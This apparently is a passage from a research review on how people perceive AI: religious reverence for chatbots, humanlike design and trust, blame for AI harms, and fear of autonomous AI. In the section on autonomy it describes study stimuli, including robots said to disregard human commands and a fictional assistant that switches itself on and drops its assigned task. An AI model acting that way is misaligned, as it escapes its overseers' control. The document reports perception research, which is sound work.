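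Zheng and colleagues also expected religious people to see more human traits in AI, since religions often attribute intention to unseen forces. In the second survey, the more religiously active people did see slightly more human traits in chatbots. But once the researchers took the other factors into account, neither religious activity nor general deference to authority separately predicted how strongly people saw human traits in chatbots.

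The figures for the general habit may be too high. Participants reported how often they consulted chatbots and the other sources on the same scale, so anyone who tends to choose high numbers would appear to seek more advice from both. The surveys also cannot show whether religious practice causes people to consult chatbots. As Zheng and colleagues point out, asking for advice is not the same as following it.

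Other research links religion to a worse opinion of AI. *God or the machine* (2026) reports two studies, one of them with 411 religious Americans, in which more religious people had more negative attitudes towards AI. The researchers examined an aversion to "playing God" as one possible reason.

Both sets of results can be right, because Zheng and colleagues asked about using a product, while the study of religious Americans measured whether people saw AI as a threat. A churchgoer may ask a chatbot how to handle a quarrel with her sister and still think that building ever more powerful machines is wrong.

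AI may also compete with religion. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* describes an experiment in which 1,400 people read about three advances in either AI or another science. Those who read about AI reported weaker religious conviction afterwards. This could happen if people transferred their reverence from God to machines, but also if AI made human abilities seem less special or religious explanations less necessary.

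### Chatbots in religious life

People have built chatbots for many religions. *Prompts and Prayers* (Cheres, Groza and colleagues, 2026) lists QuranGPT, Gita GPT, Robo Rabbi and BibleMate, among others. The anthropologist Webb Keane calls chatbots that offer religious guidance "godbots" and compares them to older ways of consulting an unseen authority, such as oracles. Zheng and colleagues, citing press reports, write that millions of people have used chatbots presented as spiritual guides, or even deities, to explore moral teachings or confess their failings.

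Some places of worship have also tried AI. A temple in Malaysia unveiled an AI version of Mazu, a Chinese sea goddess, that devotees can interact with. A church in Switzerland offered advice from an AI Jesus. In 2023 a Lutheran service in Germany had ChatGPT preach and recite prayers through an avatar, and a rabbi in New York delivered a sermon written by ChatGPT.

Cheres and colleagues present such cases as signs of what they call GPTheology, a new outlook in which people treat AI models as semi-divine oracles. The cases are weak evidence for that. Someone who consults the AI Mazu may revere the goddess and regard the software as a way to reach her, much as a worshipper can revere a saint without believing that the statue is the saint. Others may just be curious. These cases also became news because they were unusual, so they do not show what most temples and churches do.

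Religious institutions have often resisted reverence for AI. When the website Catholic.com launched an AI "priest", public backlash led the site to remove the character's clerical title within two days. In a 2025 document, the Vatican warned against replacing God with artefacts.

The clearest case of organized AI worship is Way of the Future, a church that the Silicon Valley engineer Anthony Levandowski founded in 2015. Its mission was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". The church was short-lived and remained on the fringe. It was also devoted to a machine that did not yet exist, so it is little evidence of how people regard the chatbots they use.

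### Talk of AI as a god

Far more people talk about AI in religious language than belong to anything like an AI church. Cheres and colleagues cite the anthropologist Beth Singler, who studied online talk of being "blessed by the algorithm" and found people speculating about AI as a new god. People who use such a phrase may be expressing a belief, or they may mean that they got lucky.

Cheres and colleagues studied this talk by collecting 2,051 posts and comments from six Reddit forums. Three were about futurism and transhumanism, and the others were about AI, philosophy and Christianity. Some users hoped that AI would let them live forever by copying their minds into machines, and others feared that it would bring the Antichrist. Some used chatbots to simulate conversations with dead relatives and called this a blessing. One user called the singularity, a predicted moment when AI surpasses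 human intelligence, the "Rapture of the Nerds".

The method was almost certain to find religious themes. The researchers searched for phrases such as "AI god", "worship AI" and "pray to AI", and took the highest-ranked posts. They had a language model extract the "religious or spiritual points" from each text, which produced 7,857 statements, or nearly four per text. A model with that instruction may extract a spiritual point from an ordinary remark. Some search phrases were also ordinary, such as "I ask AI for life advice" in the category for prayer and ritual.

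In individual posts, the religious framing arose organically, as Cheres and colleagues say, because users chose religious words themselves. But the search selected posts for those words, so the collection can show that such ideas exist and what forms they take, but not how common they are, even on Reddit.

It is also hard to tell whether users are joking. One user said he was polite to chatbots so that "when the AI revolution comes, it will spare me", and another was "ready to serve the AI Goddess". Cheres and colleagues acknowledge that both may be joking, but argue that religious comparisons are more than figures of speech. The same problem arises when people say that a printer hates them. To tell a joke from a belief, researchers would have to interview users or look at what they do, for instance whether they give up money or time for the AI they claim to serve.

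Cheres and colleagues also compare experts' warnings about AI with prophecies. Some critics go further and argue that the fear of superintelligence is itself a projection, but warnings that resemble prophecies can still be correct.

### What invites reverence

Several features of chatbots resemble what people expect of a god or an oracle. One is that their workings are hidden. Even specialists cannot fully explain why a large language model gave a particular answer, and Cheres and colleagues compare accepting such an answer to accepting a mystery of faith. But hidden workings cannot be enough to inspire reverence, since few people understand how a refrigerator works and hardly anyone reveres one. According to Tully and colleagues, the machine also has to do something that seems to require human qualities.

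Zheng and colleagues note that chatbots do not tire, answer in private, seem not to judge, and draw on vast amounts of text. They are also available at any hour, as long as their servers are running. Projection could make these ordinary features of software seem extraordinary, because a person who knew something about every subject, never slept and was never impatient would be a saint or a genius.

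Chatbots also give fluent answers with no visible author. With a book or a sermon, people can ask who wrote it and what the writer knew and wanted. A chatbot's answer draws on the writing of many people and reflects how a company trained the model to answer, but none of this appears on the screen. The words can therefore seem to come from nowhere, or from a source above ordinary human interests.

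Users may supply some of the wisdom they find in an AI's answers, as ELIZA's users did. People who consult an oracle do the same when they work out how a vague answer applies to them. Modern chatbots rely less on the user's interpretation because they can give detailed and useful advice. But if a user asks about the meaning of her life, nobody can check the answer, and how deep it seems may still depend heavily on how she interprets it.

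The 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues found that people see similar minds in machines and gods, which may also make it easy to imagine a machine as a god. None of the studies of awe tested whether this resemblance matters or varied availability or the visibility of an author, so these explanations rest mostly on analogy.

### Reverence, vigilance and fear

Cheres and colleagues worry that people who regard AI as an infallible oracle will trust it too much and become easier to mislead. The concern is sensible, but they cannot test it with their Reddit data because they did not observe whether anyone followed bad advice.

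*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel, 2026) proposes a related danger that does not involve religion. If an AI seems to understand users, they may trust it more on factual questions, although understanding someone is no evidence of being right. Awe might work in a similar way if people who see a machine do one task astonishingly well assume that it is reliable on others.

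Tully and colleagues came closest to measuring vigilance when they had students rate their use of ChatGPT on a scale. A rating of 4 meant checking the facts before submitting ChatGPT's work, and 5 meant submitting it as written. Students who knew less about AI gave higher ratings on average, but they were also more likely to use the tool at all, so the average does not show whether they were more willing to skip the check. The study did not measure awe either.

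Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same chatbot with either an awe-inspiring or a plain introduction, planting errors in its answers and counting how many each group caught. The failed attempt to make AI-generated music seem magical suggests that a few sentences of introduction might not be enough to inspire awe.

The evidence on fear is a little better. In the study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI felt more awe and were more afraid that it would turn against humans or make them obsolete, yet they were slightly more open to AI products. This would fit with awe lowering the risk people see in a product while raising the threat they see in AI as a whole. The study does not establish this, because lack of knowledge could lead to awe and fear separately, and the paper does not report whether those who felt the most awe were also the most afraid.

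Reverence could also make people more careful. On Reddit's Christianity forum, users discussed whether joining human brains to AI could produce the Antichrist. Someone who believes it could may think AI has supernatural power and therefore refuse to use it.

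## When does a humanlike machine seem safer to use?

A humanlike machine seems safer to use when people think its manner shows competence, or when they feel they can control it. A name, a face or a friendly tone usually makes a machine seem more human. But in the largest experiments, these features did not increase trust on average, and in some situations they made the machine seem riskier.

### Power and control

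In *Gaming with Mr. Slot or Gaming the Slot Machine?*, an early study that did not involve AI, Kim and McGill (2011) gave human features to a slot machine and a disease. They expected the effect to depend on how powerful the observer felt. People who feel powerful might expect to get their way with a humanlike machine, as they do with other people, while those who feel powerless might expect it to take advantage of them.

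In the first experiment, 61 students wrote about a time when either they had power over someone or someone had power over them. They then looked at a picture of a slot machine and imagined playing it. Three small red bars at the top of the machine formed two eyes and a mouth for half of the students, and a single strip for the others. The rules and winning combinations were the same for both groups.

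In the second study, 84 students did the same writing task and then read about skin cancer. One version of the text called skin cancers members of a "crime family" that attack people and range from petty thieves to killers. The other described the disease in ordinary medical terms.

| Perceived risk | Humanlike version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Slot machine, students who recalled having power | 4.53 | 5.02 |
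| Slot machine, students who recalled lacking power | 5.41 | 4.81 |
| Skin cancer, students who recalled having power | 6.08 | 7.00 |
| Skin cancer, students who recalled lacking power | 7.45 | 6.59 |

The slot machine scores are out of 7 and combine how risky the game seemed, how unlikely students thought a win was, and how small a prize they expected. The cancer scores are out of 9. In both experiments, human features lowered perceived risk for students who had recalled having power and raised it for the powerless group. The powerful group was also more willing to play the machine with a face than the plain one (4.13 out of 7, against 2.27), while the powerless group was more willing to play the plain one (3.71 against 2.71).

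Kim and McGill attribute this to perceived control. Students who had recalled having power felt more able to resist or fight off the humanlike cancer than the plain one (4.56 versus 3.71 out of 7), while those who had recalled lacking power felt less able to (3.75 versus 4.37). This sense of control was an illusion, because having had power over other people does not protect anyone from cancer or improve the odds on a slot machine.

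The reversal between the two groups was statistically significant in both experiments. But of the four comparisons in the table, only the one for powerless students and the slot machine was significant on its own, and each version had only about 15 to 21 students per group.

A third experiment tested the reverse effect, whether winning or losing changes how humanlike a machine seems. Seventy-nine students played ten rounds on a slot machine rigged so that they won either seven or three. Those who had recalled having power thought the machine looked more like the one with a face after winning (6.55 out of 9) than after losing (4.62). The powerless group showed the opposite pattern, but the difference was not significant. People may be more likely to see a machine as humanlike when it treats them as they expect other people to.

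A slot machine takes its players' money and a disease harms its victims, so it makes sense to ask whether one can resist them. Kim and McGill wondered whether a humanlike vaccine, which prevents harm, would produce a different result. Driverless cars and AI advisers resemble the vaccine because they are supposed to serve the user, and people also have to judge whether the machine works well.

### A car with a name and a voice

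In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, others rode in a self-driving car, and a third group rode in a self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley says the research was done through a grant with General Motors, and that carmakers wanted to know whether people would be willing to hand over control.

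People in the humanlike car, which had a name and a voice, reported more trust in it, according to *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science (APS). Their heart rates also stayed calmer during a simulated accident, which is useful evidence because people cannot easily adjust their heart rates to please a researcher. But the name and voice gave passengers no information about how well the car could drive, and nobody in a simulator risks injury.

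### An investment adviser called David

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied a situation where bad advice could cost the user money. In their online experiment, 1,256 people, over 90% of them from the United States, asked a simulated AI adviser how to invest their savings. Participants followed suggested prompts, and the conversation ended with a specific recommendation.

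The researchers made the adviser's picture, name and style of communication each either machinelike or humanlike, which gave eight versions. They randomly assigned each participant to one version. Participants used it and then rated how human the adviser seemed, from 1 to 7.

| Feature | Machinelike | Humanlike | Difference in how human the adviser seemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Distant and procedural | Friendly, with small talk and "thinking" pauses | +0.29 |
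| Picture | A computer | A photo of a person | +0.20 |
| Name | bot#156 | David | +0.01 |

Style had the largest effect, the picture had a borderline effect and the name had none. The version with all three humanlike features scored 0.57 points higher than the version with none.

Participants also rated two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is the judgement that an adviser is competent and reliable. Affective trust is a feeling of closeness, including the sense that the adviser cares. Finally, they rated how risky it would be to follow the recommendation.

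The eight versions did not differ significantly in either kind of trust, and the paper reports no test of whether they differed in perceived risk. Its main analysis compares participants by how human the adviser seemed to them, regardless of version. Those who found it more human had more cognitive trust (a correlation of 0.39) and affective trust (0.59) in it. They also saw slightly more risk in its recommendation (0.10), although one would expect trust to make it seem safer.

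### Two opposite links to perceived risk

Reani and colleagues used mediation analysis to interpret this. The method splits the link between two variables into a part that runs through a third variable, here cognitive trust, and a part that does not. The calculation has three steps.

1. For each extra point on the human-likeness scale, cognitive trust was 0.218 points higher.
2. Among people who found the adviser equally human, each extra point of cognitive trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Multiplying the two figures gives the indirect effect, a reduction of about 0.070 points.
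3. Among people with equal cognitive trust, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.154 points more perceived risk. This is the direct effect.

Together, the two effects give an overall increase in perceived risk of 0.084 (0.154 − 0.070) for each extra point of human-likeness. A more humanlike adviser was therefore associated with lower perceived risk only to the extent that it also seemed more competent.

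Affective trust was linked to slightly higher perceived risk in several analyses and had no clear link to it in others. The paper's abstract states that both kinds of trust reduced perceived risk, but the results support this only for cognitive trust.

The indirect effect reduced perceived risk more among people who said they knew little about finance (by 0.093 points) than among those who said they knew a lot (by 0.060). The abstract describes the effect as positive for the second group, but the figure in the results is negative. The direct effect increased perceived risk, by 0.04 points among the less knowledgeable (not significant) and by 0.16 among the more knowledgeable. For people who knew little, the two effects add up to a small reduction in perceived risk, about 0.05 points for each extra point of human-likeness. For people who knew more, an adviser that seemed more human was associated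 with more perceived risk overall.

The researchers suggest, but did not test, that knowledgeable people may take a warm tone as a sign of salesmanship or loose reasoning, or feel uneasy about something almost human. Participants also rated their own knowledge, so some of the "knowledgeable" group may have been confident rather than knowledgeable.

All these effects are small. If the links are causal, the fully humanlike design would lower perceived risk through cognitive trust by about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, even among people who knew little about finance. The risk question also covered the investment itself, so some people may have rated the risk high because any investment can lose money, whoever recommends it.

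Mediation analysis cannot show that the links are causal. The researchers assigned the designs at random, which made the groups alike on average, so a clear difference between them would be evidence of the design's effect. But nobody assigned participants to find the adviser human or to trust it. Someone enthusiastic about technology may do both. The order could also be reversed, if people who thought the investment was safe concluded that the adviser must be competent. The analysis would give the same result in each case. Reani and colleagues acknowledge that their results show which judgements go together, but not what causes them. To learn more, researchers would have to change trust itself, for example by showing some participants a record of the adviser's past recommendations.

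The designs did not measurably change trust, but human-likeness could still affect it. If human-likeness raised cognitive trust at the rate found in the first step, the most humanlike design would add only about 0.12 points. With roughly 157 people per version, the experiment was too small to detect a difference that small reliably.

Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) provide similar evidence in *Believing Anthropomorphism*. They had 2,165 Americans use a simulated language model that answered either in text or in both text and speech. As Reani and colleagues summarize the results, people who saw the system as more human thought its information more accurate, which in turn lowered the risk they saw in the consequences of misinformation.

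### More human, but no more trusted

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested humanlike design in several countries, with a chatbot people could talk to freely. First, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food, and were asked what had made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well GPT-4o understood their perspective and 23% its response speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

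The researchers used these answers to design an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. One set of humanlike features changed the chatbot's presentation by giving it a name, a human emoji in place of a robot, informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length. The other set made it more sociable by having it show warmth, ask personal follow-up questions and adapt to the user's style. Each participant's chatbot had one set, both or neither.

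Both sets made the chatbot seem more human, as intended. Each alone raised its rating for human-likeness by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and together they raised it by 0.39. They did not significantly change how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed.

To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth 2.5 US cents each. Participants could send any number of points to the AI, which received three times as many and decided how many to return. The more they trusted the AI to be generous, the more they would send. People sent practically the same amount to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one (p = 0.97). Self-reported trust did not rise across the whole sample either. People wrote more to the most humanlike chatbot, mainly because it wrote more to them.

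Results in some countries differed from the average. Brazilians said they trusted a humanlike version more and were more inclined to use it again and to see it as a friend. Japanese participants reacted in the opposite way to the version with humanlike presentation but no added warmth. This conflicts with the common idea, also mentioned in the paper, that Japanese traditions of attributing spirit to objects make people readier to accept humanlike machines. But the country comparisons were exploratory, with about 100 people per version in each country, and they covered so many outcomes and designs that some differences probably arose by chance.

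Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also found that people who saw the chatbot as more human tended to trust it more. In the financial-advice experiment, too, the design did not change average trust, but people who perceived more human-likeness tended to show more trust. Studies that only ask people for their impressions may therefore overstate how persuasive humanlike design is.

Trust did not rise, and the researchers suggest this was because the chatbot seemed no more competent. That is plausible, but the points game measures whether people expect an AI to share, which has little to do with competence. Chatting about food also involves hardly any risk, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond to a humanlike chatbot that gave medical or financial advice.

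### Intelligence and feeling work in different directions

The study by Colombatto and colleagues, which found a large gap between people's ratings of ChatGPT's intelligence and of its feelings, also measured whether they followed its advice. The 410 participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants' answers. It contradicted people's first answer 39% of the time, and in those cases they switched 58% of the time.

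People who rated ChatGPT higher for capacities such as reasoning and memory followed its advice more often, while those who rated it higher for feelings such as happiness and fear followed it slightly less often. The researchers suggest that people take knowledge and memory as signs of accuracy, and emotion as a sign that a machine may be volatile or biased. Users of companion apps, who tended to see more consciousness in ChatGPT, also followed its advice less.

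People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25). In the task, however, they were no more likely to take its advice, and possibly a little less likely (a correlation of −0.10).

These results are correlations, and the task was factual, so feelings would not obviously help. Colombatto and colleagues point out that a capacity for emotion might count in an adviser's favour if the question were about a relationship or mental health.

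Warmth may also matter more when the AI is a colleague. In the first of six studies in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism on Perceived Warmth and Competence of Artificial Intelligence* (Cui, Qiao and Liu, 2026), 278 people imagined an AI joining their team to evaluate employees, with full authority over decisions that could affect pay or lead to dismissal. Some read a friendly greeting from "Archie", an intelligent assistant, while others read the same job description for "algorithm HRA". The greeting made the AI seem warmer, and people who saw it as warmer were more willing to cooperate with it. In the last study, which used pictures of robots, a more human appearance made people less willing to cooperate, so humanlike language and a humanlike body can have opposite effects.

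When the University of South Carolina (2025) asked 1,009 US adults in July 2025 which type of AI they would trust more in everyday life, 42% chose AI that is clearly machinelike and specialized in technical solutions, 29% chose AI that communicates more like a human and understands context and emotion, and 29% saw no difference. Only the first option mentions technical skill, so some respondents may have chosen it for its competence rather than its machinelike manner. In the ten-country study, however, 80% of the participants, who had just used a chatbot, said they would prefer a more humanlike one. People may enjoy talking to a humanlike system without thinking its answers are safer to rely on.

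### Who gets the blame?

Seeing a mind in a machine also affects whom people hold responsible after it causes harm. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* opens with a case from 2020, when only 7 of Stanford Medical Center's more than 1,300 resident physicians received doses in the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations, while some administrators and remote workers were on the list. The centre's leaders apologized and blamed "very complex algorithms", and protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks". But people choose the rules that such an algorithm applies, and people decide to use it.

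Joo tested whether perceiving a mind in an AI shifts blame towards it. In the first study, 180 people read scenarios based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. When people rated the AI one point higher on a seven-point scale of mind, they gave it 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about 3 percentage points less.

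The second study, with 163 people, varied the AI's description. Some participants read about "Tay", a tall 30-year-old who has a dog and likes Star Wars, while others read about an AI with no personal details. This time they rated each party's fault separately, so blaming one did not require blaming another less. Participants blamed the humanlike AI more, by 0.66 points out of 7, but did not blame the company less. The description also did not change how much they liked or trusted the AI.

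In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old, and again divided 100% of the responsibility. In the humanlike version, the AI was called Tony, liked to play the guitar and could "make intentional decisions". Participants assigned more of the responsibility to Tony than to the unnamed AI, and less to the company in Tony's case. Both differences were barely significant in a one-tailed test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. Neither would have met the usual threshold in the more common two-tailed test.

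In all three studies, people blamed an AI more when they saw more mind in it. There is less support for the claim that they therefore blame other people less. Blame on the company fell only when the shares had to add up to 100%, which forces someone's share to fall when the AI's rises. Even then, people blamed the company more than the AI. Participants in the third study were also told that the AI, Tony, acted intentionally. That is a reason to blame anyone, so the result may not come from human features such as the guitar.

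A fixed total is sometimes realistic, however. When several parties share the cost of a settlement, one pays less if another pays more. An AI has no money and cannot decide to test the next version more carefully, so people who get angry at it may put less pressure on those who can reduce the risk.

Joo's results seem to conflict with the simulator study, in which APS reports that people blamed the humanlike car less. In the simulator, however, another driver caused the accident, so passengers who thought their car was competent had good reason to excuse it. In Joo's scenarios, the AI itself did something wrong, and seeing a mind in it made the act seem more deliberate. Seeing a mind in a machine may thus lead people to blame it less for accidents it didn't cause and more for its own misconduct, though no experiment here compared the two situations directly.

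### When is lower perceived risk a mistake?

When people perceive less risk, they may be correcting an overestimate of the danger or mistakenly thinking a system is safer than it is. Suppose people think that a plain-sounding adviser gives bad advice 20% of the time, and that the same adviser with a friendly voice does so 10% of the time. The friendly voice brings their estimate closer to the truth if the true figure is 5%, but takes it further away if the true figure is 40%. Their estimate falls by the same amount in both cases, so an experiment that measures only opinion cannot show whether the voice helped or harmed them.

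Most of the experiments on humanlike design did not vary how well the system worked. The two self-driving cars in the simulator could drive equally well, and every version of the chatbot in the six-country study used the same model. This isolates the effect of the design, but it does not show whether people can still tell a good system from a bad one when both are humanlike. To test that, researchers would need to give participants reliable and unreliable systems, each in a plain and a humanlike version, and count how often people accept bad advice and reject good advice.

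Colombatto and colleagues' data offer a partial test because the accuracy of the advice varied between participants. People who received more accurate advice were no more likely to follow it. Participants also did not become more cautious over the 40 questions, although only about 62% of the advice was correct, no better than their own first answers. Changing their minds did not improve their scores. But they never learned the correct answers, so they had little chance to discover how good the advice was. The study also did not vary how human ChatGPT seemed.

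Feedback may not be enough to correct users' trust in a machine that seems human. Colombatto and colleagues cite 2016 research by de Visser and others in which people were slower to lose trust in a humanlike system after seeing it make mistakes. This could keep users from abandoning a generally reliable system too soon after a rare error, but it is dangerous if the errors show that the system is unreliable.

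Wrongly trusting a chatbot about a recipe may waste an evening, but wrongly trusting it about a medical problem can cause lasting harm. Reani and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people rated AI-generated medical advice as more trustworthy than doctors' advice, even when the AI's advice was wrong. When the stakes are this high, users need some evidence of accuracy that does not depend on how the answer sounds.

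Some humanlike behaviour is evidence that a machine is safer to use. A chatbot that asks which medicines a user already takes can give safer advice, provided it uses the answer. One that admits uncertainty helps users decide what to check, provided the answers it marks as uncertain are wrong more often than its other answers. Reani and colleagues recommend that automated financial advisers show what data a recommendation rests on and how uncertain it is, and add friendly language only alongside that information. A name or a photograph is not evidence of accuracy, because developers can add either to a good system or a bad one.

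## When does a machine with a mind seem more dangerous?

A machine with a mind seems more dangerous mainly when people believe it can act on its own. Believing it can feel has a less consistent effect. Describing existing AI in human terms seems to make little immediate difference to people's views, unless the description also tells them something new about what the AI can do. These results concern the threat people see in AI in general, not the risk of using a particular product.

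### An assistant that switches itself on

Stories about AI often give a machine both independence and feelings, so it is hard to tell which frightens people. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) separates the two, defining autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. Autonomy is a form of agency, but an AI can have some agency without autonomy, for example if it plans well but pursues only goals that people set.

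In pilot studies, 374 people described what "autonomy" and "sentience" meant to them. They connected autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control. Their idea of sentience was broader. They mentioned feelings and awareness most, but also free will and humanlike intelligence.

In the four main experiments, 2,702 US adults read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. The autonomous version could turn itself on at any time. When a breeze cooled the room, it switched itself on, gave up its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. The non-autonomous version stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation. The sentient version felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content for a long time afterwards, while the non-sentient version felt nothing.

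All participants then read about a working day on which Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general. To measure perceived harm, they rated their agreement from 1 to 7 with three statements, for example that robots and AIs may harm future generations. Three more statements measured support for bans on advanced AI.

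In the first experiment, people who read about the autonomous Corion rated AI about 0.48 points more harmful than people who read about the non-autonomous one. The standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary, was about 1.7 points. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives a Cohen's *d* of 0.28, the measure the researchers used for many of their results. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the autonomous version would rate AI more harmful than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 58% of the time. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

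The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so each person read about a Corion that was only autonomous, only sentient, both or neither. The paper uses a different statistic for these two experiments, so their *d* values in the table are approximate conversions.

| Experiment | People | Capacity | Effect on perceived harm | Effect on support for bans |
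|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | +0.28 | Not significant |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy | +0.24 | Not significant |
| 3 | 741 | Sentience | Not significant | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomy | +0.11 | Not significant |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentience | Not significant | Not significant |

Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, but the effect was small, and smallest in the largest experiment. The average effect, weighted by experiment size, is a *d* of about 0.16. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen reader of the autonomous version would perceive more harm than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 55% of the time.

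### Why feelings matter less

Sentience made AI seem more harmful in the experiment that did not mention autonomy, but not in the later experiments, which stated whether Corion was autonomous. Without that information, participants seem to have inferred autonomy from sentience. They rated the sentient Corion as much more autonomous than the non-sentient one (*d* = 1.64), although the text described only its senses and feelings.

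Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience frightens people mostly because it makes them think of autonomy, and an exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment gives this some support. They also raise the possibility that people's reactions to the idea of a feeling machine had changed by the third experiment, which was run after the release of ChatGPT.

People can see more mind in a machine without seeing more danger in it. In the third experiment, sentience affected how much mind people saw in Corion far more than autonomy did (partial eta squared of 0.61, against 0.14), but only autonomy affected how harmful AI seemed.

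The conclusion that autonomy is more threatening than sentience comes from the separate experiments. It rests on autonomy having a significant effect where sentience did not, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference. The researchers' meta-analysis of their four experiments found a larger average effect for sentience (*d* = 0.90) than for autonomy (*d* = 0.70). But it pooled 42 effects on all the outcomes, including perceived mind and the belief that AIs deserve fair treatment, so it does not show that sentience is more threatening.

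Earlier research cited by Pauketat and colleagues found that an AI with both thought and emotion frightened people more than an AI with only one. The new experiments give this little support. In the third, people who read about a Corion with both capacities saw more harm in AI than those who read about one that had neither or was only sentient. In the fourth, which had nearly twice as many people, no two versions differed significantly.

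### More fear, but not more support for bans

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful but never significantly raised support for bans. This is surprising because in all four experiments, people who saw more harm in AI also tended to favour bans (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58). People's general outlook on technology could explain that correlation by influencing both answers. A short story about one assistant may briefly change how worried they feel without changing their support for bans.

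The choice of questions may also have contributed. One was about a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans" and another about a ban on developing sentience in AI. Someone alarmed that an assistant could choose its own goals might see no reason to support either ban.

Sympathy could also have counteracted fear. People who read about the autonomous Corion agreed more strongly that AIs deserve respect (*d* = 0.44), even though they also saw more harm in AI. In the two larger experiments, sentience also increased moral concern for AI. Readers who felt sorry for a sentient assistant that had just been blamed and overworked might hesitate to ban such machines, which would fit the drop in support for a ban in the third experiment. But support rose in the second experiment and did not change in the fourth, so the drop may have been due to chance.

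An earlier paper, *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), did find that people viewed robots more negatively when told that robots could act autonomously. Americans watched a video of robots performing various tasks. Some were told that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, which psychologists call realistic threats, and to human identity and distinctiveness. They also had a more negative attitude to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Realistic threats often accounted for more of this difference than identity threats did.

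The robots' ability to ignore commands may explain why viewers reacted more strongly than Corion's readers. An assistant that stops doing arithmetic to read about the wind is independent but hardly menacing, whereas a robot that can refuse an order raises the question of who is in charge. Another possible reason is that the study asked about research on robots, the technology its viewers had just seen. *Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019) also linked people's sense of control and their concern for human uniqueness to aversion to autonomous technology.

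People can be ambivalent about autonomous robots rather than simply hostile, since these robots can do more useful work without supervision but are also harder to stop. *Robocalypse?* describes an experiment in which 163 German students read about a robot called VIVA with either high or low autonomy. The students felt more torn about the highly autonomous version, though this difference was no longer significant in an adjusted analysis. They did not report more conflicting thoughts and feelings about it.

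These reactions need not come from projection. A machine that can turn itself on, change its goals or ignore commands is harder to control, whether or not it resembles a person. A reader could reach that conclusion by thinking about off switches or by imagining a resentful employee, and the ratings would be the same either way. Drawing conclusions about AI in general from Corion is harder to justify, because a made-up assistant is not evidence of what real systems can do.

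### The case against human terms

If a story about a machine's abilities can change how threatening AI seems, everyday words for AI might too. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the objections critics have long made to human terms in writing about AI. The linguist Emily Bender, for instance, objects to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations", because the word suggests that the system perceives things and has experiences. Rainer Rehak argues that such metaphors lead people to overestimate or misunderstand what a system can do.

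Adriana Placani and others warn that this kind of hype can feed fears about job losses and encourage officials to use AI for tasks it does badly, such as identifying suspects by their faces. Others worry that children, elderly people and people with illnesses will rely too heavily on a machine that sounds as if it understands them. In these critics' view, describing AI in human terms inflates both hopes and fears, because an AI that "thinks" and "decides" seems more useful and more dangerous than one that calculates.

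The argument depends on a human term making readers assume a human ability, that assumption changing their opinion of the system, and that opinion affecting what they do. Hou and colleagues point out that critics have mostly taken it for granted that such terms change how people see AI.

Two earlier studies had begun to test whether human terms affect how people judge AI. In 2024 Nanna Inie and colleagues, including Bender, compared descriptions of AI products with and without such terms and found no overall effect on trust. In 2025 John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy compared the labels "trustworthy" and "reliable" for AI in cars and also found no overall effect on people's judgements. Both studies left open the possibility that the effect depends on the technology, the wording or the question. They also dealt mainly with views of products, whereas many of the critics' concerns are about AI's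 place in society.

### Changing only the words

Hou and colleagues tested a wider range of opinions in the first half of 2026. Their analysis covered 815 people in the United States with no background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions about the articles right, so the remaining participants had clearly read them.

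Some participants read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products. The researchers edited excerpts from published articles that were neutral about AI, making two versions of each with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other replaced this with "the mechanisms behind them".

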